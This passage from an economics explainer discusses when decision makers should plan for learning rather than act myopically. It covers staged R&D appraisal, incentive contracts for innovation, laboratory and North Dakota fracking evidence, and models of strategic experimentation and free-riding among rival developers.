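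A myopic seller with many independent alternatives loses little by giving up on some good ones. Suppose the seller with the 50-cent product has ten new products to try instead of one new price, each with a 60% chance of strong demand, and that it stays with its current product when two look equally good. If a product has strong demand, the seller keeps it forever with probability 2/3, and it eventually drops every weak one. Each new product it tries therefore has a 40% chance of becoming a permanent success, and with ten to try, the seller ends up with a strong one 99.4% of the time. The chance would be lower if the products were versions of the same idea, because one failure would count against all of them.

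A short horizon leaves little time to use what one learns. Bartroff and Lai point out that the myopic dose is best for the last patient in a trial. In Harrison and colleagues' simulations, staying at least 0.2 away from the uninformative price cost more over ten customers than staying 0.05 away, but less over a hundred. Impatience has the same effect as a short horizon. In the example with two prices, a seller who gives each customer less than about 0.71 times the weight of the previous one should give up after a single refusal, as the myopic seller does.

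A trial may also be too expensive. Bastani and colleagues cite an unsuitable advertisement that loses a customer permanently. For the seller with a weight of 0.9, continuing with the new price after a first refusal is worth about 32 cents in total. If continuing had a one-off cost above that, the forward-looking seller would stop as well.

The checklist below applies to a developer that is deciding whether to plan for learning.

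| Question | Myopia costs more if | Myopia costs less if |
|---|---|---|
| What does the present choice reveal about the alternatives? | Nothing | Enough to show whether they are better |
| Does evidence arrive in other ways? | No, only from trying the alternatives | Yes, from varied users or with time |
| How many decisions will the answer affect? | Many, and they matter nearly as much as today's | Few, or the developer heavily discounts them |
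| How many independent alternatives are there? | One or two | Many |
| What does a trial cost, including harm that cannot be undone? | Little compared with what it could reveal | More than the information is worth |
| Does a new technology improve with use? | Yes, after a poor start | No, its first results are typical |

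## Why do decision makers undervalue what they would learn?

A developer that would gain from planning for what it will learn may still fail to do so. It may appraise projects without counting the value of learning, or pay its managers in a way that leads them to avoid informative risks. Its past success may keep it close to what it already knows, or the value of learning may be too hard to calculate. Some of these causes can also lead to too much experimenting.

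### Valuing a project as if nobody could stop it

Decision makers often appraise a project by comparing its expected benefit with the full cost of completing it. Suppose testing a drug costs 20 and bringing it to market costs another 100. The drug is equally likely to be worth 160 or 40, and the test will show which. The expected benefit is 100 and the full cost is 120, so the project seems to lose 20.

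But the company can stop after a bad test. It pays 20 for the test, and half the time it goes on to gain 160 − 100 = 60, so the project is worth −20 + 0.5 × 60 = 10. The information value of the test is the difference between the two valuations, 30, because the test lets the company avoid a loss of 60 half the time.

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, give the general rule for two stages. Let B be the expected benefit, K₁ and K₂ the costs of the two stages, and s the amount by which the first stage will raise or lower the estimate of the benefit, with equal probability. If the developer would stop after bad news, the project is worth starting when

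B + s > 2K₁ + K₂

The ordinary appraisal compares B with K₁ + K₂ and leaves out s, which measures how much is learned from the first stage. If the drug were worth 180 or 20 instead of 160 or 40, the ordinary appraisal would still show a loss of 20, but the true value would rise from 10 to 20.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, solve the problem for a developer that can review a project continuously. They assume that the uncertainty about the benefit follows a bell curve and shrinks in proportion to the cost still to be paid. The developer should continue as long as

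C ≤ E[ Y | Y ≥ m ]

where C is the expected remaining cost, m is the expected benefit, and Y is a normally distributed quantity with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation as the benefit. With a remaining cost of 100 and no uncertainty, the developer needs an expected benefit of at least 100. With a standard deviation of 60 it needs only about 70, and with a standard deviation of 125 it should go on even if the expected benefit is zero. It will finish the project only if the news along the way is good enough.

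Sometimes the early stage produces only information. Roberts and Weitzman's example is a seismic test, which does not change how much oil is in the ground. An oil company that would expect to lose money by drilling without the test may still be right to pay for it, because the company will then drill only if the result is encouraging.

Weitzman and colleagues applied the theory to the US government's 1980 decision on whether to subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. They estimated that $10 billion would pay for three to five full-sized plants, each using a different process, and would remove uncertainty with a standard deviation of $10 a barrel. On their figures, a government that had to commit to the entire industry at the start should go ahead only if it expected coal fuel to cost at least $2.54 a barrel less than oil. A government that could stop at any time should start even if it expected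 coal fuel to cost up to $11 more. If it could decide only once, after spending the whole $10 billion, the limit would be about $3.35 more, so most of the value comes from having many chances to stop.

Weitzman and colleagues' best estimate was that coal fuel cost $44 a barrel when oil cost $30. With that $14 gap, the government should not have started if oil prices were not going to rise. If coal were the only cost of making the fuel that rose with oil prices, an oil price increase of 1.5% a year would be enough to justify starting. The inputs were rough, and they inferred several of them from conversations with energy specialists.

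They call the all-or-nothing question a common mistake and cite government papers on crash programmes, but they don't measure how often appraisers make it. Asking that question is not always a mistake, because the ordinary appraisal is correct if the decision to start is irrevocable. An organisation that never cancels a project once it has begun should therefore value its projects as if it had to complete them.

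Staging also makes success and failure harder to judge afterwards. In the drug example, the company cancels the project half the time and loses the 20 it spent. Starting was still the right decision, but a manager whose superiors look only at results may not want to be responsible for that decision.

### Managers who bear the cost of failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, studies an employee who, in each of two periods, can use a familiar method, try a new one or shirk. Suppose a success is worth 100 to the owner and the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 0.35 probability of always working and otherwise never works.

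Trying the new method first yields an expected 35 in the first period instead of 50. In the second period, the employee continues with the new method if it succeeded and returns to the old method if it failed, so the expected return is 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 50 = 67.5 instead of 50. Over the two periods, the owner therefore expects 102.5 from trying the new method and 100 from ignoring it.

A manager who might leave after the first period has less reason to experiment, because the loss comes in that period and the gain comes in the next. Here the loss is 15 and the gain is 17.5. If the manager shares in each period's results and has more than a one in seven chance of leaving before the second, the familiar method is better for the manager, although the owner would gain from the new one.

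There is some evidence that managers behave like this. Manso cites Dechow and Sloan (1991) and Bushee (1998), who found more short-term behaviour among chief executives near retirement and in firms whose institutional investors hold shares briefly. He also cites a survey of financial executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in which most said they would pass up a profitable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. These findings concern short-termism in general, and passing up a profitable project is a mistake even if the project would teach the firm nothing.

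An employee who is certain to stay may also refuse to experiment if the new method takes more effort. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) turned Manso's model into a game with the numbers above, adding an effort cost of 0.25 for the familiar method and 0.75 for the new one. An employee who receives 10% of the revenue doesn't try the new method, because it raises their expected pay by 0.25 but their effort costs by 0.675. The owner would have to offer 27% of the revenue to make the new method worth trying.

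Paying only for the second period's results works better because the employee then loses nothing by failing in the first. Trying the new method is worth 5.58 to them after accounting for effort, compared with 4.75 for shirking in the first period and using the familiar method in the second. The owner also pays less, an expected 6.75 in wages instead of the 10 that the employee would have earned from the familiar method under the simple 10% share.

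Manso derives the cheapest contract that gets an employee to experiment. The contract pays nothing for an early success on its own, because the familiar method is more likely to produce one. It rewards success in the second period, and an employee who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for an early failure.

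The owner cannot see which method the employee used, so this last feature depends on which results are better evidence of experimenting. When the new method works with a probability of 0.35, a first-period failure is 1.3 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, and two successes in a row are 1.4 times as likely, so the owner should reward two successes. When the probability is 0.3, the ratios are 1.4 and 1.2, so an early failure is the better evidence. Paying for failure would also tempt the employee to shirk, so the owner has to combine it with a large reward for later success. The employee in the model doesn't mind risk, so tolerating failure is not meant as insurance.

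The owner has to commit to the whole plan in advance. Manso proves that a series of one-period contracts cannot do as well, and sometimes cannot make the employee experiment at all. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also pushes the employee towards the familiar method. Manso suggests that share options that executives can use only after many years, together with generous severance pay (a "golden parachute"), come close to the ideal contract. Critics object that such terms protect managers who simply perform badly.

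### The lemonade stand experiment

Ederer and Manso tested these predictions with people who ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period, subjects chose a location, a price, a colour, and how much sugar and lemon to use. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The school was the best location, but subjects who moved there had to change at least two other choices substantially to earn as much as with the old recipe.

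Ederer and Manso randomly assigned subjects to five contracts. One group received a fixed wage, another received half of the profits from all 20 periods, and an "exploration" group received half of the profits from the last ten periods only. Two more groups had the exploration contract, but their game ended early if they earned less than 800 francs (the game's currency) in the first ten periods. One of these two groups received 250 francs if the game ended early. Subjects could reach 800 francs without experimenting.

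| Contract | Subjects | Early choices outside the business district | Subjects at the school at the end | Best profit in any period, in francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 128 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 117 |
| Exploration | 47 | 82% | 80% | 145 |
| Exploration with threat | 71 | 47% | 45% | 126 |
| Threat and parachute | 78 | 59% | 65% | 134 |

(The last two columns leave out subjects whose game ended early.)

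The exploration group tried other locations most often and was the most likely to find the best one. Fixed-wage subjects also had nothing to lose by failing, but they put in less effort. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 in the other two groups that faced no threat of an early end, and were less likely to keep a record of their results. The threat of an early end undid most of the benefit of the exploration contract, and the parachute restored part of it. The evidence for the parachute is weaker than it looks in the table, because its effect on finding the school was not statistically significant when Ederer and Manso counted every subject's location after ten periods.

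Subjects might have taken the contract itself as a hint about whether to experiment. To rule this out, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 subjects both the profit share and the exploration contract, and let each roll a die to decide which applied. Of those who got the exploration contract, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of those who got the profit share.

The profit-sharing group's result reveals the most about how people value learning. These subjects received half of everything the stand earned, so raising total profit also raised their own pay. Yet they earned an average of 96 francs per period for the stand, compared with 111 in the exploration group, whose members were paid nothing for the first half. They would probably have earned more for themselves if they had experimented as much as the exploration group. Their contract cannot explain why they experimented less, since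 it gave them a fixed share of any gain from learning.

Ederer and Manso point to risk aversion. Among the profit-sharing subjects, the more risk-averse tried fewer locations and were less likely to find the school. But they also note that subjects didn't know how much other locations might pay and may have been too pessimistic. A manager could therefore experiment too little, even under a contract that perfectly matches the owner's interests, if the manager is more risk-averse than the owner or more pessimistic about the alternatives.

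### What success teaches an organisation

An organisation can also drift away from experimenting without a badly designed contract. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) argues that this drift is a side effect of learning from experience. The paper contrasts exploration, the search for new knowledge, with exploitation, the use and improvement of what an organisation already knows. Exploitation usually brings clearer and quicker results. As an organisation repeats what has worked, it becomes better at it, and so gives up more each time it tries something else.

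Levinthal and March call this the success trap. Their example is Ford, which became so good at making the Model T cheaply that it had to close its plant for a long time to change over to the Model A. Similarly, the expert firm in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model stays with an old technology because it runs that technology so well. Frequent changes of management make the trap worse, because managers who will soon move on give little weight to distant returns.

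A department can also overlook what other departments could learn from its experiments. Marketing and production, for example, each run their own experiments and judge them by their own results. Skilful adjustment at lower levels of the organisation can also hide the need for a larger change. If a weapons maker loses orders at home but its sales staff find buyers abroad, its directors have less reason to ask whether it should make something else.

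The last tendency that Levinthal and March describe, overlooking failures, can make an organisation too bold. Suppose that 80 equally able managers each run three projects, and every project has an even chance of success. On average, ten managers will succeed all three times. If the company promotes those ten, its leaders will all owe their perfect records to luck, and they are likely to underestimate the risk of the next project.

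Rare accidents are another case. If a plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, 82% of such plants will run for 20 years without one. Levinthal and March therefore expect people who work on nuclear safety to become overconfident. Most scientists who hope for a major discovery never see one, so they become underconfident and think it less likely than it is.

Organisations can also experiment too much. In what Levinthal and March call the failure trap, a new idea does badly, the organisation replaces it with another, and that one does badly too. Most new ideas are poor, and even good ones tend to perform badly until people have had practice with them. Organisations are also slow to lower their targets, so they keep abandoning ideas before the ideas have had time to improve.

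Poor results may therefore lead to more experimenting, whereas in Callander and Matouschek's performance trap they lead to less. Levinthal and March partly reconcile the two views. Studies of risk taking suggest that people take more risks as they fall further below their target, but become very cautious once their survival is in doubt. They also tend to be cautious when they are slightly above their target. On this account, a moderately successful developer would be among the least likely to try something new.

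Levinthal and March consider too little exploration the more common problem, but they argue from earlier studies and examples and don't measure how common either trap is. Since their theory allows for both too little and too much exploration, almost any organisation's behaviour can be made to fit one of the traps after the fact. The theory is easier to test where it links the direction of the error to past results, such as whether performance was above or below target.

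### How well do people solve the problem in a laboratory?

Experiments can study how one person handles a clear problem without the influence of an organisation. The standard test is a bandit problem with a known and an unknown option. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), as quoted by Malladi and colleagues, found "surprisingly little prior work" of this kind. According to Ederer and Manso, the results of experiments by Meyer and Shi (1995) and by Banks, Olson and Porter (1997) broadly agreed with the theory.

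In Ederer and Manso's own game, thirty subjects looked for gold in two periods. Mountain 1 contained gold half of the time, independently in each period. Mountain 2 contained gold in both periods with probability p and otherwise in neither. Mountain 1 corresponds to the familiar method in the earlier example and Mountain 2 to the new one, with the same effort costs. Each subject played with several values of p and under each contract, and stated in advance what they would do in the second period if they found gold in the first and if they did not.

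A subject who is indifferent to risk and receives 10% of the gold from both periods does best to choose Mountain 1 first when p is 5% or 35%, and Mountain 2 first when p is 45%. A myopic subject would choose Mountain 1 in all three cases, because it is more likely to yield gold in the first period.

| Chance that Mountain 2 is rich | Best first choice with a 10% share | Subjects who chose Mountain 2 first | Loss from the wrong mountain, in US cents |
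|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Mountain 1 | 4 of 30 | 159 |
| 35% | Mountain 1 | 9 of 30 | 14 |
| 45% | Mountain 2 | 18 of 30 | 34 |

At 45%, most subjects chose the mountain with the lower immediate chance of gold, so they were evidently not myopic. But 12 of the 30 did not, and so experimented too little, while at 35% nine experimented too much. With so few subjects, the difference between nine and 12 is not evidence of a general bias in either direction. The errors also cost little money. Few subjects chose the wrong mountain when it would cost them an average of $1.59, and many more did when it would cost 14 or 34 cents.

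Dislike of risk might explain some of the caution at 45%, because a subject who starts with Mountain 2 finds no gold 27.5% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who stays with Mountain 1. Dislike of risk cannot explain why some subjects chose Mountain 2 at 35%, where the chance of finding no gold rises to 32.5%. Those subjects may have overestimated the value of the information, enjoyed the gamble or made a mistake.

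Ederer and Manso also ran a version without telling subjects the value of p. Only 11 of the 30 profit-sharing subjects then tried Mountain 2. Someone who considers every value of p equally likely should treat the chance as 50% and choose Mountain 2, so most subjects either thought the chance was lower or disliked not knowing it. This version is closer to a developer's situation, because a developer usually has to form its own belief about a technology.

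When p was 35%, the exploration contract raised the number of subjects who tried Mountain 2 from nine to 24, and it raised the owner's expected profit, given what subjects chose, from 87 nuggets to 91. But tolerating failure costs the owner money when there is little worth discovering. When p was 5%, 17 of the 30 subjects on the exploration contract did nothing in the first period, and the owner's expected profit was 59 nuggets, compared with 76 under a simple profit share.

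### Tests with related options

In those games, trying one option revealed nothing about the other. Malladi and colleagues gave subjects a row of 100 positions, each hiding a prize of up to a dollar. Subjects paid a fixed cost to uncover a position, stopped when they liked, and kept the best prize they had found. In some versions neighbouring prizes could differ by at most 10 cents, and in one by at most 5 cents.

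Subjects skipped most positions that could not beat their best prize, and they took longer steps away from low prizes. Their steps were even longer when a tighter limit meant that a low prize ruled out more of the positions around it.

In another version, prizes fell on either side of a single peak. Subjects gradually narrowed down the range that could contain the peak. When they knew that at least one position held a full dollar, they were less likely to stop, and they became more selective as they ruled out possible positions for it. Malladi and colleagues conclude that people are quite sophisticated in this kind of search.

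This shows that subjects could draw the right conclusions from what they found, but not that they planned ahead. Malladi and colleagues point out that the predictions also hold for a searcher with limited foresight. A subject who looked only one step ahead could therefore have passed the test. Subjects also faced no irreversible steps, since they could always keep their best prize.

### Oil companies in North Dakota

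The most detailed field evidence comes from hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which a firm pumps water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil. *Experiential and Social Learning in Firms* (Covert, 2015) studied all 4,408 wells that 82 firms fracked in North Dakota's Bakken Shale between 2005 and 2012. For each well, a firm chose how much sand and water to use. More of either could release more oil but was expensive, and the best amounts varied from place to place.

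The setting is unusually good for studying learning because the state's regulator publishes each well's inputs and output six months after fracking. Covert could reconstruct roughly what each firm knew when it made each choice. He used Gaussian process regression to estimate how oil production depends on sand, water and location. This method assumes that similar choices have similar results, as they do on the random paths in Callander's and Wong's models.

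Judged with all of the data up to 2012, firms captured 21% of the profit they could have made in 2005 and 60% in 2012. They improved by moving towards the best amounts of sand and water, and Covert found no sign that experience helped them get more oil from the same inputs. Over the whole period, the average well earned about $8 million and would have earned about $16 million with the best choice of inputs. An earlier draft by Covert put the share captured at 67%, so the figure depends on how he estimated production.

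This comparison uses facts that firms did not yet have, so Covert repeated it with only the information available at the time. By that measure, firms captured 79% of the possible profit in 2005 but only 60% in 2012. Early on, there were few wells to go by, just 32 in 2005 and 2006 together, and the limited evidence supported roughly what firms were doing. Later results supported using much more sand, but firms increased their use more slowly than the evidence justified. By 2012, they were forgoing about $8 million per well, based on the evidence available to them.

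A firm that experiments might give up expected profit on purpose, so this loss alone does not show a mistake. To check, Covert estimated how firms traded off expected profit against uncertainty. In his model, a firm is more likely to choose a design with a higher value of

a × (expected profit) + b × (standard deviation of profit)

where the choices in the data determine the weights a and b. A firm that cares only about expected profit would have a b of zero. A firm that experiments would have a positive b, because an uncertain design usually teaches more. Computer scientists use rules of this form, which add a bonus for uncertainty, to make programs explore.

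Covert found that b was negative. Firms valued a $1 reduction in the standard deviation as much as an extra 34 to 63 cents of expected profit. Suppose one design has an expected profit of $10 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, and another has an expected profit of $9 million with a standard deviation of $1 million. A myopic firm that is indifferent to risk would choose the first design, and so would a firm that wanted to learn. The typical firm in the Bakken would lean towards the second.

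These were capable firms with access to capital, run by people trained in engineering and business. Most also gave less weight to their competitors' wells than to their own, although by 2012 the average well belonged to a firm that had fracked 171 wells and could study 2,786 fracked by others. When Covert allowed for this lower weight in a further test, firms still preferred the less uncertain designs.

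An impatient firm would place no value on what it might learn next year, and a firm that expected to learn from its rivals' wells might leave the experiments to them. Either motive would bring b down to zero, but neither explains why b is negative, because neither gives a firm a reason to give up expected profit for certainty. Covert suggests that engineers may avoid uncertain designs because they worry about their careers, as Manso's theory would predict, and that firms short of capital may be unable to afford these designs if they cost more. Debt would make uncertainty more attractive, because lenders bear part of the loss when a gamble fails.

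The estimate cannot separate these causes, since b sums everything that makes a firm like or dislike uncertainty. A firm may have valued what it would learn but disliked risk more. The standard deviation is also an imperfect measure of how much a firm would learn from a well. Production differed greatly between neighbouring townships, so a surprising result in one may have been of little use in the next.

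The calculation also assumes that firms would have read the evidence as Covert did. He had to assume they already had some of his own final estimates, such as how smoothly production varies with sand and water, and he calls this a strong assumption. A firm that doubted more sand would help may have chosen what it thought was most profitable. In that case, its mistake was that it gave the existing evidence too little weight, which it could have corrected without experimenting.

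The same industry seems to do better when it explores for oil. Covert cites Levitt (2011), who found that the timing and location of exploratory drilling fit a model of forward-looking learning. One possible reason is that everyone involved in exploration expects most of the early spending to buy information, whereas a fracking engineer who tries an unusual design risks a well that would probably have made money with a standard design.

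## What happens when others can learn from a developer's steps?

The oil companies in North Dakota could study one another's wells because the regulator published the results. A company can then learn without paying for a trial, and its own trials help its competitors. Economists call this strategic experimentation. Even developers who look ahead perfectly tend to run too few trials in this situation, because each considers only its own gain.

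Suppose two developers face the three-level technology, and a pilot by either reveals the state to both. At a belief of 0.2, a pilot is worth −0.4 to the developer that runs it. The other developer learns the result a period later without getting stuck at level 1, which is worth 0.2 × 10 × δ, or 1.8 if δ is 0.9. Neither developer will run the pilot, even though it would be worth 1.4 to the two together.

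At a belief of 0.5, running the pilot is worth 3.5 and watching the other developer run it is worth 4.5, so each would rather the other went first. If both follow the same rule, each runs the pilot with a probability of 26% per period, which makes the other indifferent between running it and waiting. In any period there is a 55% chance that neither runs it. Each developer expects 3.5, the same as it would get alone, so the delay cancels the whole benefit of having two developers.

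### Three cutoffs

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study developers who divide their effort between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option pays s per unit of time. If the risky option is good, it produces successes at random times and pays more than s on average, at a rate of g per unit of time. If it is bad, it never pays anything. Its quality is the same for all developers, and they see each other's choices and results. One example is a group of health authorities trying the same new drug. Developers can return to the safe option at any time, so no choice is irreversible.

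One success proves that the risky option is good. Until that happens, the developers gradually become less confident that it is good, and they have to decide when to give up on it.

A myopic developer compares today's expected payoffs, μg and s, and stops when the belief μ falls to s/g. A forward-looking developer also counts what a success would be worth. Let m be the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes, so that m is low if developers are patient or successes are frequent. Trying for a moment longer costs s − μg per unit of time. The possibility of a success is worth μ(g − s)/m, because a success would raise all later payoffs from s to g. The two are equal when

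μ = ms / ((m + 1)(g − s) + ms)

In a cooperating team of N developers, all would adopt the option after a success, so a success is worth N times as much. The formula is the same, with m + N in place of m + 1.

Let s be 1, g be 2 and m be 0.5. This value of m fits a discount rate of 5% a year and a good option that produces a success every ten years on average. The table shows what happens when the starting belief is 0.6.

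| Who decides | Belief at which trials stop | Developer-years of trials before giving up | Chance of giving up on a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic developer | 0.50 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Lone forward-looking developer | 0.25 | 15.0 | 22% |
| Cooperating team of four | 0.10 | 26.0 | 7% |

### What developers do without cooperation

Suppose now that each of the four developers maximises its own payoff, given what the others do, and bases its choice only on the current belief. Keller and colleagues show that there is exactly one equilibrium in which all the developers behave alike. However many developers there are, the belief in this equilibrium never falls below 0.25, the lone developer's cutoff, so four developers are as likely to miss a good option as one.

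The four developers are also slower. Each starts to hold back once the belief falls below about 0.47. At a belief of 0.4, each puts only 15% of its effort into the risky option, so together they put in 61% as much as a lone developer would. Two developers would together put in 92% as much. As the belief approaches 0.25, the developers' effort shrinks so fast that the belief never reaches that level.

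Developers can do better by taking turns, with one acting as pioneer while the others watch. Trials then go faster, especially if the developers share the burden evenly. But if they swap roles a limited number of times, whoever runs the last trial can expect nothing more from the others, so it stops at 0.25 as it would alone. Keller and colleagues also find equilibria with infinitely many swaps, each turn shorter than the one before, in which the total amount of trials comes close to the team's. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, regard these equilibria as a quirk of continuous time, with no equivalent when some time passes between decisions.

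Threats are another way to limit free-riding. In a model by Hörner and colleagues, developers can respond to past behaviour, so all the others stop trying if one slackens. When a single success is conclusive, this threat can keep everyone at full effort until the belief falls to 0.25, but no further. After a success, everyone will use the risky option whatever anyone did before, so the threat has no force in the case that makes trying worthwhile. If news arrives in small amounts, the threat remains credible after good news and can sustain as many trials as a cooperating team would run. The result requires developers to see one another's efforts and respond quickly.

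### When trials encourage others

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) presents an earlier model in which news arrives in small amounts. Developers free-ride in this model too, but they also have a reason to try more than they would alone. A good result makes the others more optimistic, so they run more trials, and the first developer learns from those. Bolton and Harris call this the encouragement effect.

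*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) gives two conditions for a pioneer to continue trials past the point where a developer working alone would stop. The trials must make others more likely to return to the risky option, and what the others then do must be valuable to the pioneer. When one success is conclusive, only a success can bring the others back, and after that the pioneer has nothing left to learn from them. In the model of Keller and colleagues, trials therefore stop where a lone developer would stop.

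The encouragement effect reduces free-riding in Bolton and Harris's model but does not outweigh it. The effect may be stronger when trials build up knowledge that leads to better innovations later. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, finds that in this case shared knowledge speeds up discovery and gives innovators another reason to explore, which can substantially reduce free-riding.

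### When the news is of breakdowns

With a dangerous technology, developers are often waiting to see whether something goes wrong. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives the example of aircraft makers that wanted to replace nickel–cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

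In the simplest version of their model, a bad technology breaks down at random times and a good one never does, so the first breakdown shows everyone that the technology is bad. Until then, the belief that it is good keeps rising, so a developer that starts at full effort continues until a breakdown. The cutoff is now the belief a developer needs to start.

In Keller and Rady's numerical example, the safe option costs 2 per unit of time, each breakdown costs 8, and a bad technology breaks down once per unit of time on average. The discount rate is 1, and μ is the probability a developer assigns to the technology being good. A myopic developer compares 8(1 − μ) with 2 and starts if μ is at least 0.75. A lone forward-looking developer knows it will switch back after one breakdown, which lowers the expected cost of trying the technology to 5(1 − μ), so it starts at 0.60. When two developers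 cooperate, both learn from a breakdown that either one has. The expected cost for each is then 4(1 − μ), and they start at 0.50.

Two developers that don't cooperate do better when waiting for a breakdown than when waiting for a success. At beliefs above 0.67, they act exactly as the cooperating pair would. Below that they reduce their effort, but they stop only at 0.54, which is below the lone developer's cutoff. An encouragement effect arises even though a breakdown is conclusive, because a period without one is inconclusive good news. A developer that gets through such a period makes the other more willing to try, and can then learn from the other's attempts.

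Keller and Rady find that when pessimistic developers take turns, the one who goes first does better than the one who waits. If the first developer has no breakdown, the other takes over and bears the cost of the next trials while the first watches. When developers are waiting for a success rather than a breakdown, the one who goes first does worse.

Free information can even leave developers worse off, which is impossible for a single decision maker. If the two developers in the example behave alike and have a belief of 0.60, each has an expected cost of 1.65 per unit of time. A public hint equally likely to move the belief to 0.55 or 0.65 would raise each developer's expected cost to 1.68, because it would also change how much the other developer tries.

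In this model, when two developers can learn from each other, each starts using a possibly dangerous technology while more pessimistic about it than they would be alone. This brings them closer to what is best for the pair, but only because each breakdown harms no one except its user. If breakdowns also hurt bystanders, even a cooperating pair might start too early.

### Free-riding in the laboratory

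In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the model of conclusive successes with 100 people in Sydney, who played six games each in groups of two or three. The safe option paid 10 points per second. The risky option had an even chance of being good, and if good, it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds. Each game ended at a random moment, after 120 seconds on average. With these numbers, a myopic player should stop using the risky option when their belief that it is good falls to 0.40, and a lone forward-looking player should stop at 0.23.

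Everyone could see the other group members' choices and results. In half the groups, the risky option was either good for all members or bad for all. In the other half, the computer drew each member's option separately, so nobody could learn anything from the others. Hoelzemann and Klein used the same random draws for both halves.

At beliefs between 0.23 and about 0.35 (the "free-riding range" in the table), a lone player should keep trying the risky option, but a player with partners may be tempted to let them try it instead. At higher beliefs, the risky option is better whatever the others do.

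| | Pairs, shared option | Pairs, separate options | Threes, shared option | Threes, separate options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky option, free-riding range | 50.5% | 77.6% | 51.0% | 77.9% |
| Time on the risky option, higher beliefs | 67.5% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Time with exactly one member trying | 63.4% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 8.0% |
| Average points per game | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

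Players with a shared option tried it much less in the free-riding range, yet earned more because they learned from their partners. They often took turns trying it. Only 29% of them tried it until some point and then gave up for good, compared with 83% of players with separate options. This pattern fits the equilibria with pioneers better than the one in which threats keep everyone trying together.

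Players with a shared option also held back at higher beliefs, where they had no strategic reason to, which weakens the case for deliberate free-riding. In pairs, the gap between shared and separate options was significantly larger in the free-riding range than at higher beliefs, but in groups of three it was not. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players may have meant to free-ride at the right beliefs but misjudged which beliefs those were.

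In *Be My Guinea Pig*, an earlier experiment by Boyce, Bruner and McKee, one of two players had less to lose by trying the risky option. When only one of them tried it in the first period, it was that player at least 96% of the time, as predicted. Players still undervalued the information they would gain, which gave them a reason to try the option too little, in addition to the chance to learn from the other player.

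But people do not always free-ride. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) studied pairs in which one member's success paid both. In theory, members who can see each other's effort should try less, because a visible failure after a large effort discourages the partner. In the study, members tried harder when they could see each other's effort, and they also tried harder on a joint project than on separate ones. The best explanation seems to be that they wanted to set an example and establish a norm of high effort. This may not carry over to rival companies, which don't share the payoff from a success.

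### When results are private

Companies can often see that a rival is still working on a technology without seeing its results, and the rival's persistence is itself evidence about the technology. Suppose two developers each start with a belief of 0.5 that a technology is good. A trial succeeds half the time if the technology is good and never if it is bad. Each developer runs one trial, and the first fails, which lowers its belief to 0.33. If it saw the other fail too, its belief would fall to 0.20. Now suppose it sees only whether the other continues. Developers always continue after a success and continue half the time after a failure. If the other continues, the first developer's belief rises to 0.43. If the other stops, it must have failed, so the first developer's belief falls to 0.20.

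When developers see each other's choices but not results, one may continue after a failure so that its rival stays optimistic and keeps producing information. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) shows that two such developers run at least as many trials as they would if results were public. If neither chooses at random, they run between one and two times as many unsuccessful trials before giving up as a cooperating pair would. Keeping results private can therefore lead to too much experimentation instead of too little. But the developers can't encourage each other forever. As each comes to expect the other to continue whatever happens, it learns less from seeing the other continue, and after enough failures of its own it stops.

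In Moscarini and Squintani (2010), *Competitive experimentation with private information*, two firms compete for an invention that only one can win. Each starts with a private assessment of how promising the project is, pays to stay in, and sees only whether the other has left. A firm that leaves cannot return.

Suppose each firm's assessment is a score from 0 to 10, and firms with lower scores leave earlier. If any rival with a score below 4 would have left by now, a rival that remains has a score between 4 and 10, which averages 7 if those scores are equally likely. If the rival leaves at that point, the remaining firm learns that the rival's score was only 4. If the remaining firm was already close to leaving, it then leaves at once and wishes it had left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. The firm had reasoned correctly, since 7 was the right estimate given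 what it knew.

Conversely, a firm with a low score may leave, see its rival carry on for much longer, and realise that the project was more promising than it thought. In an earlier version of the paper, Moscarini and Squintani (2007) find that such early exits can make total research inefficiently low if society is impatient enough.

The survivor's curse also suggests how an outsider could detect private information. If everyone had the same information, firms with different costs would leave at different times. If they leave almost together, each was probably relying on the other's apparent confidence. Moscarini and Squintani point to the "fifth-generation" computers of the 1980s, which were meant to use massive parallel processing. Teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe all took up the idea in the mid-1980s and gave it up in the early 1990s, after the few machines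 they built had failed commercially. This fits the theory, but public news of those failures could also have led the teams to stop at about the same time.

Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2021), in *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption*, study researchers who may act early to get ahead of a rival. They find that sharing results can lead to more experimentation than secrecy and leave society better off.

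## Does a race make developers behave as if they were myopic?

A developer has a reason to let others go first if rivals can learn from its trials, but it has a reason to hurry if they can take the gain for themselves. If it could lose the whole gain by waiting, it may act as a myopic developer would, even though it knows what it could learn by waiting.

### Waiting when a rival may act first

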